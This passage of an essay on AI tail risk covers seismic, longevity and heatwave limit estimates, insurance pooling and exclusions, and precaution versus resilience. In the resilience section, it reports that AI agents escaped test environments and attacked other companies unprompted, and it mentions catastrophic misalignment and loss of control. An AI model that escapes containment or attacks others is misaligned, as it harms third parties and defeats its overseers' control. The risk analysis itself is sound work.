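Models with a time trend assume that the tail changes gradually. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, instead considers a system that is safe until some quantity passes a critical value, then jumps to a harmful state. The quantity might be computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system, though Perrier notes that what it represents is still open to debate.

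Below the critical value the loss is zero. What happens above it depends on how the loss behaves near the threshold. Perrier's proof assumes that the loss becomes arbitrarily large as s approaches s_c from above, for example in proportion to (s − s_c)^(−q) for some positive q. A loss larger than y then requires s to be within a distance proportional to y^(−1/q) of the threshold. If s is about equally likely to fall anywhere in that narrow range, then for large y:

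P(loss > y) ∝ y^(−1/q)

This is a power law with α = 1/q, even if s has a thin tail. It also implies, oddly, that systems that only just cross the threshold do the most harm.

In the paper's main example, a type of sudden transition called a fold, the harmful state instead starts small and grows with the square root of s − s_c. If the loss is the square of that state, it is proportional to the distance past the threshold and has the same kind of tail as s. An exponential s gives exponential losses, and an s with a maximum gives bounded losses. A threshold alone is therefore not enough to produce a heavy tail. The analyst has to assume either that losses grow without bound near the threshold or that s is already heavy-tailed, and Perrier has no data to support either assumption.

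The model is more useful as an example of how stationarity can fail. Suppose that s follows a bell curve whose average starts four standard deviations below the threshold and rises by one standard deviation a year. At the start, the chance of at least one crossing in 1,000 uses is only about 3%. Three years later, about one use in six crosses the threshold. The early record would consist almost entirely of zeros, so an analyst would have no trend in losses to fit, although measurements of s would show it approaching the threshold. Perrier recommends monitoring quantities of this kind, but nobody has yet established which ones to monitor for AI or what their critical values are.

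## Upper limits estimated in other fields and how they fared

Seismologists, demographers and climate scientists have estimated upper limits from records far longer and more reliable than any record of AI incidents. Japan's earthquake catalogue, for example, goes back to the year 684. The limits estimated in these fields have not usually held, which gives us less reason to trust an estimated endpoint for an AI harm.

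### The largest possible earthquake

In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. This follows the Gutenberg–Richter law, which gives the chance that an earthquake above magnitude m₀ also exceeds m as 10^(−b(m − m₀)), with b usually close to 1.

Each unit of magnitude also means about 32 times as much energy, so an exponential tail in magnitude is a power law in energy, with a tail index of about 0.67. Without a limit, the mean energy of an earthquake would be infinite, which is physically impossible. Seismologists therefore cut the law off at a maximum possible magnitude M:

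F_M(m) = (1 − 10^(−b(m − m₀))) / (1 − 10^(−b(M − m₀)))

Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011), in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude in the framework of a doubly-truncated Gutenberg-Richter model*, asked whether M can be inferred from a catalogue of past earthquakes if this formula is exactly right. For a given value of M, the chance that all N earthquakes in the catalogue would be no larger than the largest one observed, μ, is F_M(μ)^N. A 95% confidence interval contains every value of M for which this chance is at least 5%.

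Higher candidates make the observed maximum look more surprising, but only up to a point. As M goes to infinity, the chance levels off at:

(1 − 10^(−b(μ − m₀)))^N

If this value is above 5%, the analyst can't reject any candidate, however large, and the interval has no upper end.

Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014), in *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, applied the method to Japan, which has some of the best data in the world. The catalogue they used has 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more up to 2012, the largest of magnitude 9.0, and b is 0.92. The chance levels off at 7.3%, so a finite interval exists only for confidence levels below about 93%:

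| Confidence level | Upper end of the interval for M |
|---|---|
| 80% | 9.4 |
| 90% | 10.0 |
| 92% | 10.6 |
| 95% | none |

As a rough rule, excluding an infinite M with 95% confidence requires a catalogue long enough that a law with no upper limit would predict about three earthquakes above the largest one observed. For Japan, such a law would predict about 2.6 earthquakes above magnitude 9.0 in more than 1,300 years, slightly fewer than the rule requires.

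Bayesian methods have the same problem. Once M is well above the largest observed earthquake, raising it further hardly changes the probability of the data, so the total probability over all values of M can't be made to add up to 1. An analyst can fix this by assuming a ceiling for M, but Holschneider and colleagues show that the answer then depends heavily on the ceiling, and for that reason they call the resulting intervals "essentially meaningless".

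The 2014 paper covers the easier task of deciding between two given values of M. In Japan, a test with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a maximum of 9.0 would still fail to reject it about 17% of the time if the true maximum were 9.5. Experts had proposed a range of maximum magnitudes for each of eight zones in parts of Switzerland and its neighbours, where there are four nuclear power plants. Distinguishing the lowest value from the highest, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, would take between about 500 and 3,700 years of records, depending on the zone. Holschneider and colleagues prove that no other test would do better under the same assumptions.

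Some statisticians are more optimistic. Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017) apply newer methods for truncated tails to earthquakes at Groningen, a gas field in the Netherlands, and present upper confidence bounds for the maximum magnitude there. The two positions may be compatible, because the interval above is also finite when a catalogue has many moderate earthquakes and its largest earthquake is well below what a distribution with no upper limit would have produced. However, few catalogues meet these conditions.

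### The Tohoku earthquake

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan, on 11 March 2011 released about 11 times as much energy as the "maximum credible earthquake" for that part of the Japan Trench. According to RMS's *A Look Back at the 2011 Great East Japan (Tohoku) Earthquake* (2021), a retrospective by a company that models catastrophes for insurers, that maximum had been 8.3, and the 450-year record contained nothing comparable. Fujiwara, Morikawa and Okumura, in *Revision of seismic hazard assessment after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake*, confirm that the national hazard maps had not considered an earthquake of this kind. About 20,000 people died or went missing.

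The low limit had support from theory as well as from the earthquake record. *The Size of the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake Need Not Have Been a Surprise* (Stein and Okal, 2011) explains that before December 2004, seismologists knew of magnitude 9 earthquakes only where young sections of the Earth's crust were sinking quickly beneath another plate. A model based on the age and speed of the plates predicted at most a low magnitude 8 off Tohoku. According to *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck*, a critique of hazard mapping, the mapmakers did not account for the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, which had already invalidated this model, or for deposits from old tsunamis, which showed that three large earthquakes had struck the Tohoku region in the past 3,000 years.

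They had also divided the trench into segments. One segment can produce only a limited earthquake, but several can break at once, as happened in 2011 along about 400 km of the plate boundary. The limit for one segment therefore didn't limit the whole earthquake, just as a limit on the loss from one bank account doesn't limit the total loss when an attack spreads to other accounts.

Kagan and Jackson's *Tohoku earthquake* (2013) finds that maximum magnitudes guessed from the historical record are systematically too low, though less so as the record gets longer. After 2011, Japan raised the upper limits in its official model to as high as 9.2 for two other trenches, according to *After Tohoku*, an account by the insurance modeller Verisk. These new limits are only slightly above the largest earthquake Japan has now recorded.

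### The largest event in a stated period

Holschneider and colleagues recommend replacing the maximum possible earthquake with the finite-horizon maximum, the largest earthquake expected within a stated future period. *The Maximum Earthquake Magnitude in a Time Horizon* (Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl, 2013) shows how to estimate it.

Suppose that events above a threshold u occur independently at an average rate of λ a year. Over T years, the number of events larger than x follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT(1 − F(x)). The largest event is at most x if that number is zero, so:

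P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−λT(1 − F(x)))

For a power law with tail index α, the chance 1 − F(x) is (x/u)^(−α). Setting the probability equal to p and solving for x gives the level that the largest event will stay below with probability p:

x_p = u × (λT / (−ln p))^(1/α)

If a harm pathway has a threshold of $1 million, five exceedances a year and a known tail index of 1.5, the analyst expects 50 exceedances over ten years. The largest loss has a median of (50/0.693)^(0.667), or about $17 million, and a 95% chance of staying below $98 million. The calculation does not require an endpoint. An endpoint of $1 billion would lower the 95% level only to $96 million, because losses close to the endpoint are too rare to matter over ten years.

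Heavier tails are less convenient:

| Tail index | Period | 95% level with no endpoint | 95% level with an endpoint at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 year | $21 million | $21 million |
| 1.5 | 10 years | $98 million | $96 million |
| 0.7 | 1 year | $694 million | $308 million |
| 0.7 | 10 years | $18.6 billion | $842 million |

With an index of 0.7, the unknown endpoint more than halves the one-year figure and changes the ten-year figure by a factor of 22. The finite-horizon maximum therefore avoids the endpoint problem only if the period is short enough, or the tail light enough, that the largest expected event is far below any plausible endpoint.

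The rate and the tail index also have to be estimated from data. Zöller and colleagues tested the effect of this by simulating 10,000 catalogues, with one earthquake above magnitude 4 every ten years, b = 1 and a forecast period of 50 years. With 100 years of data, or about ten earthquakes, the future maximum exceeded the forecast 95% level in 5.5% of cases, close to the intended 5%. But the method achieved this by setting the level too high on average, at magnitude 6.44 when the correct level was 6.11. An earthquake of magnitude 6.44 releases about three times as much energy as one of 6.11.

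They also tried the method on Tohoku. Using a catalogue that ended 30 years before the earthquake, they estimated a 7% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 or more in those 30 years. Using a catalogue that ended 50 years before, they estimated a 12% chance over the 50 years. A planner who saw these figures would have known that magnitude 8.3 was not a safe limit. Zöller and colleagues warn that this is not a rigorous test, since anyone can choose a period and a confidence level that make a past earthquake look predictable.

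*The Largest Expected Earthquake Magnitudes in Japan* (Zöller, Holschneider and colleagues, 2014) used a later version of the method, estimating b from thousands of small recent earthquakes and the rate from historical large ones. It gave about a 20% chance of magnitude 9 or more in any 30 years. That seems high, because at such a rate Japan would have had about ten of these earthquakes since 684, and the catalogue contains one. It's hard to believe that old records, though imperfect, omit or understate nine. The choice of data changed the answer almost threefold, even for a question that the data can address.

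The maximum possible magnitude matters again over very long periods. Over 1,000 years, the forecast for Japan comes close to whatever maximum the analyst assumes. Zöller and colleagues assume a maximum magnitude of 10, on physical grounds.

### The longest possible life

In 2016, Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued that human lifespan has a natural limit, partly because the age of the world's oldest people had stopped rising in the 1990s. In *Human life is unlimited* (2017), Rootzén and Zholud applied extreme value theory to verified ages above 110 and argued that there is no limit. In 2018, Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues reported that the risk of death levels off after 105 among Italians, which would also mean no limit. In 2019, Jesson Einmahl, John Einmahl and Laurens de Haan analysed about 285,000 Dutch deaths at 92 or older and found strong evidence of a limit.

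These studies used large or carefully checked datasets, so poor data alone can't explain the disagreement. Much of it comes from the ages that each dataset covers. To see why, consider the hazard h, the rate at which people of a given age die. For a generalized Pareto distribution, the hazard at y years above the threshold satisfies:

1/h(y) = σ + ξy

So 1/h is a straight line. If ξ is negative, the line slopes down and reaches zero at the endpoint, where the hazard is infinite. *Is there a cap on longevity?* mentions the name "wall of death" for this. If ξ is zero, the line is flat and there is no endpoint.

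Up to at least age 105, the hazard rises with age, so 1/h falls. A generalized Pareto fit dominated by people who died at around 100 will extend that fall in a straight line to zero and produce a limit. But 1/h could keep falling without ever reaching zero. It does so in the Gompertz distribution, which demographers commonly use and in which the hazard grows exponentially. If the hazard doubles every seven years, a line tangent to 1/h at any age reaches zero about ten years later, even though the distribution has no upper limit. An analyst who matched the slope at 100 would put the limit at about 110, and one who matched it at 105 would put it at about 115. Actual fits use all the deaths above a threshold, not just the slope at one age, but they can go wrong for the same reason.

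*Is there a cap on longevity?* reanalysed data on people who had lived to at least 105 and found that the hazard of death was roughly constant after 109. Its best estimates typically gave no limit to lifespan, and the lower ends of its 95% confidence intervals were around 130 years. The paper regards extrapolations from ages of about 100 to ages of 120 or beyond as untrustworthy, and advises caution about extrapolating far above its own data, which stop at 122.

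The way researchers collect the data can also create a false limit. The main international database includes people who died between two fixed dates. For France the later date was the end of 2017, so nobody born in 1910 could appear with an age at death above 108. A plot of the highest age at death by year of birth therefore slopes downwards for recent cohorts, as though lives were getting shorter. Statisticians can correct for this by dividing each person's probability density by the chance of dying within the observation period, but some earlier studies didn't make the correction properly.

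A fitted endpoint can easily land close to the highest value already observed, as an older estimate of the limit to human lifespan shows. Fraga Alves and colleagues describe a 2007 analysis by Kaufmann and Reiss that gave ξ = −0.08 and an endpoint of 122 years. Jeanne Calment, the longest-lived person on record, had already died at 122 years and 164 days. By the sample-size rule given earlier for generalized Pareto fits, it takes about 500 exceedances to distinguish −0.08 from zero. Kaufmann and Reiss didn't claim to have found a limit, and noted that an infinite one was also compatible with the theory.

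The two sides disagree much less about how long people will live in practice. Suppose that, after age 110, half of those still alive die each year. Lifespan then has no limit, but only about one in a million people who reach 110 would reach 130. If 10,000 more people reach 110, the oldest will probably die at about 124, and has a 95% chance of dying before 128. A hard limit at 130 would lower the latter age by only about three months. Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, argue that it makes no difference whether the chance of living far beyond 120 is zero or "merely astronomically small".

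This works because the tail is thin. With a tail index of 0.7, the endpoint can substantially change even a one-year forecast, as the table above shows.

### The heatwave that passed its upper bound

The heatwave that set Kelowna's record in late June 2021 was a much clearer test of estimated upper temperature limits. It covered much of western North America and caused an estimated 619 excess deaths in British Columbia and about 300 in Washington and Oregon.

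Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, took the hottest day's maximum temperature for each year since 1950, averaged over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution that shifted upward with global temperature but kept a constant scale and shape. The fit to data up to 2020 was very good, with a ξ of about −0.4 and an upper bound of 35.5°C, with a margin of error of 1.3°C. The highest value until then was 34.0°C.

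In 2021, the temperature reached 39.7°C. This exceeded the estimated upper limit by 4.2°C, more than three times the margin of error. The margin came from refitting the model to resampled past years, so it could reflect only the variation already in the record.

Philip and colleagues tried two other fits:

| Fit | Treatment of 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Left out | Upper bound of 35.5°C, so the event was impossible |
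| Constrained | Left out, but the bound must be above 39.7°C | ξ of about −0.2, a worse fit, and at most one such event in 10,000 years |
| Full | Included | About one such event in 1,000 years, and at most one in 100 |

The bound depends heavily on ξ. With a scale of 1.6°C, it is 4°C above the distribution's location if ξ is −0.4, and 8°C above it if ξ is −0.2. The lower of these bounds looked convincing with about 70 annual maxima, but that was too little data to rely on it safely.

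Philip and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. One is bad luck: the event came from the same distribution as the others but was extremely rare. This is more plausible than it sounds, because analysts tend to study places where something extraordinary has just happened. The heatwave covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so one could occur in roughly 60 separate areas of that size. An event that happens once in 1,000 years in each area would happen somewhere about every 15 years.

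The other explanation is that something absent from earlier heatwaves, perhaps involving dry soil, amplified the heat. In that case, the event was a dragon king, and no fit to earlier years could have predicted it. The arrangement of high and low pressure was not exceptional for June or July, but the temperatures were, which offers some support for this explanation. Philip and colleagues leave the question open and assume bad luck for their main estimate. The 1,000-year figure depends on that assumption, so it is not evidence against amplification.

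### Where AI differs

The limits assumed for Tohoku and fitted to the heat data were both close to the largest event then known, and both were later exceeded. The 122-year limit on lifespan has not been exceeded, but later work found little reason to believe in it. These cases aren't a fair sample of all estimated limits, because failures attract more attention. They still show that long records, good fits and expert agreement are not enough to make a limit reliable.

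AI analysts would be working under worse conditions in two respects. First, they have no physical theory of the maximum. Seismologists know that an earthquake's energy must be finite, and can use measurements of how fast the plates move to argue that magnitudes much above 10 are implausible. This gives their long-term forecasts a rough upper limit. No comparable theory covers the financial damage from AI-enabled fraud, or the number of systems that a group of agents could compromise. Individual pathways may have limits, but if an analyst gets one of them wrong, there is no general law to bound the estimate.

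AI harms also don't come from a stable process. Zöller and colleagues could assume that earthquakes occur at the same average rate as they did centuries ago, since the plates move in much the same way. The climate is changing, but Philip and colleagues could represent the change with one well-measured quantity, global temperature. Their bound still failed. Nobody has identified an equivalent quantity for AI harms.

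A finite-horizon maximum can allow for a changing rate by replacing λT with the total number of exceedances expected over the period. In the earlier example, five exceedances a year for three years gives a total of 15 and a 95% level of $44 million when the tail index is 1.5. If the rate starts at five a year and doubles every year, the expected total is about 50 and the level rises to $99 million. The level would also change if the sizes of the losses changed, so an analyst has to forecast both. These forecasts get less reliable with every generation of AI systems, so for most AI harms the calculation is probably worth doing only for periods of up to a year or two.

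## What to decide when the data cannot settle the tail

Insurers, companies and governments have to make decisions about AI now, even if nobody can forecast its largest losses. They can require the people who think a harm is bounded to show that it is, or require the people who fear an enormous loss to show that it could happen. Neither group can prove from past losses that it is right about the upper limit, so the decision often depends on who carries the burden of proof.

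### How pooling can raise risk

The shape of the tail matters for decisions because insurance relies on pooling. An insurer's average loss is normally more predictable when it covers many independent risks than when it covers one. If the losses have an infinite mean, pooling can make the average loss less predictable.

Suppose two insurers each hold one policy, and each policy produces one loss a year. The losses are independent, never smaller than $1 million, and follow a power law with α = 0.5, so the chance that a loss exceeds t million dollars is 1/√t. If each insurer has $100 million in reserve, each has a 10% chance of ruin.

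The insurers then agree to split both losses equally, so each pays the average. With this tail index, there is an exact formula for the chance that the average exceeds t:

P((X₁ + X₂)/2 > t) = √(2t − 1) / t

At t = 100 the chance is 14.1%, so sharing makes both insurers more likely to fail. Larger reserves don't reverse the result, because the formula gives a higher value than 1/√t at every reserve level above $1 million. To keep the chance of ruin at 1%, each insurer needs $10 billion on its own but about $20 billion after sharing.

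When two insurers share their losses equally, a loss has to be about twice as large to ruin either insurer, but either of the two losses can be the one that does. A loss twice as large is less likely by a factor of 2^α, and there are two chances of one occurring. For very large losses, sharing therefore multiplies each insurer's risk of ruin by 2^(1−α), which is above 1 when α is below 1. With n policies the factor is n^(1−α). At α = 0.7, an extreme average loss is about four times as likely for 100 policies as for one.

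Chen and Wang review a general version of this result. For independent losses that follow the same pure power law with α of 1 or less, spreading a fixed exposure over several losses makes the total more likely to exceed any high threshold. Anyone who prefers smaller losses to larger ones should therefore not diversify, whatever their attitude to risk. In one model of a market for such risks, insurers may swap whole policies but never share them.

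Real losses are finite, so this result can't hold at every level in practice. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age*, argue that pooling can still fail when the heavy tail has a cut-off. Whether it does depends on where the cut-off is. In the example above, a limit of $1 billion per loss makes no difference, because a loss of $200 million is enough to ruin both insurers. A limit of $150 million reduces each insurer's chance of ruin after sharing to 1.7%, because a single loss can no longer ruin them. Since a finite limit can still be too high to help, an insurer needs one that is low compared with its reserves.

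An analyst often can't tell from a short record whether pooling will help. With 50 exceedances and an estimated tail index α of 1, the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.72 to 1.28. Across that range, pooling 100 policies instead of holding one could make an extreme average loss anywhere from 3.6 times as likely to about a quarter as likely.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have responded mostly by keeping their coverage limits low. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, told the Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it.

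Trout and colleagues think that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. For catastrophes, they expect limited private cover for losses below $50 billion, such as those from the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. They expect almost no private cover for larger losses, such as those from AI-enabled bioterrorism or loss of control.

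Much of the current cover is accidental, or "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Trout and colleagues put over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. Many insurers are now preparing to remove silent cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from product liability policies. Some insurers have gone further. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone.

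By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That number overstates how much cover has disappeared, because a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. The same article describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who expects wider adoption soon but doesn't know how broad the exclusions will be.

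The dispute was still open in October 2026. Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, was considering further exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, asks for a more careful approach and points out that there have been very few claims and that insurers don't yet understand how AI risks accumulate.

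Both facts are compatible with either excluding AI or continuing to cover it. We would expect few claims if the risk is small, but also if the tail is heavy and the record is short. An insurer that excludes AI puts the burden of proof on whoever says the losses are manageable, while Marsh wants insurers to keep covering AI until they can identify a new risk. Marsh also has a commercial interest, since it represents the companies that buy insurance.

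Insurers can make a catastrophe worse by withdrawing cover. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including only $56 billion for lives and property lost. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers, but insurers also withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects. A tail estimate based only on direct damage would miss these losses.

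### Who could pay for the largest losses

Trout and colleagues suggest several ways to pay for catastrophes that ordinary insurance cannot cover. The leading AI developers would insure each other through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Money could also come from catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but take some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, partly because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. The government would pay for losses that exceed the private cover.

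Their model is the American system for covering nuclear power accidents. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest.

The pooling result is a problem for an AI mutual. Suppose four developers of equal size share independent losses with α = 0.7. Each is then about 1.5 times as likely to face a bill above any very high level as it would be alone. The mutual would have to prevent about a third of the incidents to return its members to their original risk.

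A mutual insurer owned by AI companies might make its members safer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect each other's plants, backed by a mutual insurer, and serious incidents became much rarer. A mutual could also benefit victims even if its members' risk rose, because four companies can pay more compensation than one. The case for a mutual therefore rests more on enforcing safety and compensating victims than on diversifying risk.

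A government can borrow and tax, so it can survive losses that would bankrupt any insurer. But a government guarantee may make companies less careful. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this happened with the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy. They propose that the government charge for its support or require security measures in return.

### The case for precaution

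Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle* that if an action might cause severe harm to the whole public, its supporters bear the burden of proving with near-certainty that it is safe. They restrict the principle to harms that are both irreversible and systemic, meaning they can spread without a natural boundary. They would apply it to genetically modified crops but leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management because its damage is local.

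Their main argument is that repeated exposure to a small risk of ruin makes ruin likely. If an activity has an annual probability p of causing total, irreversible harm, the chance of avoiding that harm for n years is (1 − p)^n. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of ruin within 1,000 years is 63%. A civilisation that accepts many such risks will probably not last, however large the benefit from each. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis also fails here, because it relies on an average return that nobody would be alive to receive after ruin.

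The principle needs a rule for which unproven tails should trigger it. The sceptics' impossibility result applies to every activity, so nobody could show from records alone that the harm from email or a new crop is bounded. If the lack of a proven limit were enough to trigger the principle, it would forbid almost everything, including some precautions.

Restricting the principle to systemic and irreversible harms answers much of this objection, but someone still has to judge which harms qualify, based on how each would occur. The harm from an agent that can reach only one bank account holding $20,000 would not qualify. The harm from AI help with designing a contagious pathogen plausibly would, because a disease can spread far beyond where it starts. Harm from a defect shared by thousands of companies is harder to classify, because the damage could be widespread but mostly repairable.

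The standard of proof is also a problem. No developer can establish near-certainty from incident records. Developers might meet the standard for some uses if they can offer evidence about mechanisms instead, but their argument could still be flawed. A workable version of the principle would have to specify in advance what evidence is enough.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would rather make society better at absorbing shocks than base policy on estimates of speculative catastrophes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. Their speculative risks include catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. They would build resilience through measures such as incident reporting,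 whistleblower protection and better tools for defenders, which are useful whether or not the catastrophic risk is real.

They also argue that strict controls could increase risk. If only a few companies may develop powerful AI, everyone depends on them and a single failure can do more damage. The concentration of deployments among three model providers makes this concern reasonable, although that concentration arose without such controls.

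The argument from repeated exposure is weaker when the risk may not exist. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a risk doesn't exist and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 a year. The total probability of ruin then stays below 10%, however long the exposure lasts. But few people would accept a 10% chance of human extinction, so this doubt doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

Resilience depends on early incidents being survivable and informative, and some have been both. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies without being instructed to. The companies and their victims survived, and other developers can learn from what happened.

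Future incidents may be much larger, however. If losses follow a power law and the distribution doesn't change, the chance that the next record loss is more than r times the current record is r^(−α):

| Tail index | Typical size of the next record | Size that 1 new record in 10 passes | Chance that it is over 10 times the old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times the old one | 27 times | 20% |
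| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 4.6 times | 3% |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 0.1% |

A government that prepares for a disaster ten times worse than any so far would almost always be ready for the next record-breaking disaster if α is 3, but overwhelmed one time in five if α is 0.7. Supporters of resilience therefore also rely on an assumption about the tail. Early incidents are even less informative if the worst harm comes from a different mechanism than they did.

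Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would leave time to adapt. The evidence on speed is mixed. Business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, but 60% of business leaders in one survey had slowed adoption because they feared errors.

Resilience and precaution conflict less than they appear to, because resilience makes most sense for harms that society can recover from, and precaution for those it can't. The serious disagreement is over how much evidence should be required before treating a harm as irrecoverable.

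### Decisions that don't need an endpoint

Many decisions can be made without knowing whether a harm is bounded. One option is to plan for the finite-horizon maximum, which here means the largest harm that occurs before the decision can next be changed. An insurer that renews its policies every year mainly needs to estimate the coming year's largest loss. A regulator could do the same by approving a type of agent for one year at a time.

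This doesn't work for irreversible decisions. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall every copy. So the relevant period has no clear end, and the largest possible loss matters again.

A second approach is to work out the decision under several tail models. Take a pathway with five exceedances a year above a threshold of $1 million, and a scale of $1 million. A company can buy a safeguard for $1 million a year that stops every loss at $10 million. The expected saving depends heavily on ξ:

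| Shape parameter ξ | Expected annual saving |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | zero |
| 0 | about $600 |
| 0.3 | about $340,000 |
| 0.5 | $1.8 million |
| 0.7 | $7.1 million |
| 1 | infinite |

The safeguard pays for itself if ξ is above about 0.42, so the company doesn't need a precise estimate. With 50 exceedances the standard error is about 0.2, so an estimate of 0.9 would make the purchase an easy decision. An estimate of 0.4 would leave the company undecided, but it would know that the decision depends on whether ξ is above the threshold. Averaging the models would not help, because the single infinite value would make the average infinite however little weight it had.

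The range should also include events that no fitted curve would produce. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) notes that some researchers prefer expert scenarios when data on severe losses are sparse, and that international banking rules required banks to use scenarios alongside loss data. Suppose experts describe a provider failure that would cost the company $500 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it. If the safeguard costs $1 million a year, it pays for itself when the annual chance of this failure is above 1 in 490, even if ordinary losses have a thin tail. Judging whether the chance is above 1 in 490 is easier than estimating it exactly.

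For the most extreme harms, the range of possible losses may run from none to human extinction. Reporting that range is honest, but it doesn't settle the choice between precaution and resilience.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses, such as the one at Fukushima Daini, are another source of evidence. Suppose an agent can cause a disaster only by getting past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in 20 when reached. In 4,000 attempts, there is a 61% chance of no disaster, but about ten attempts would get past the first two safeguards. A record of near misses would show that the last safeguard was needed about once in 400 attempts. If tests show that it fails one time in 20, the estimated chance of disaster is 1 in 8,000 per attempt. The true chance is higher if whatever defeats the first two safeguards also weakens the third.

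Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool data on incidents and near misses, and governments to run an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. They cite a project in which malpractice insurers shared claims data with American anaesthesiologists. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the death rate among patients fell tenfold, to about 1 in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Other improvements in medicine probably contributed to these declines, but the project shows that competing insurers can share data.

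Companies have reasons not to report. Trout and colleagues warn that firms may conceal an investigation's findings because a court could treat them as evidence of negligence. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar and one of the report's co-authors, has proposed larger punitive damages after near misses, so that companies pay for the catastrophes they risked. This could make developers more careful, but it would also give them a strong reason to hide near misses. A government that adopted both ideas would need to protect companies that report promptly, or punish concealment more heavily than the near miss itself.
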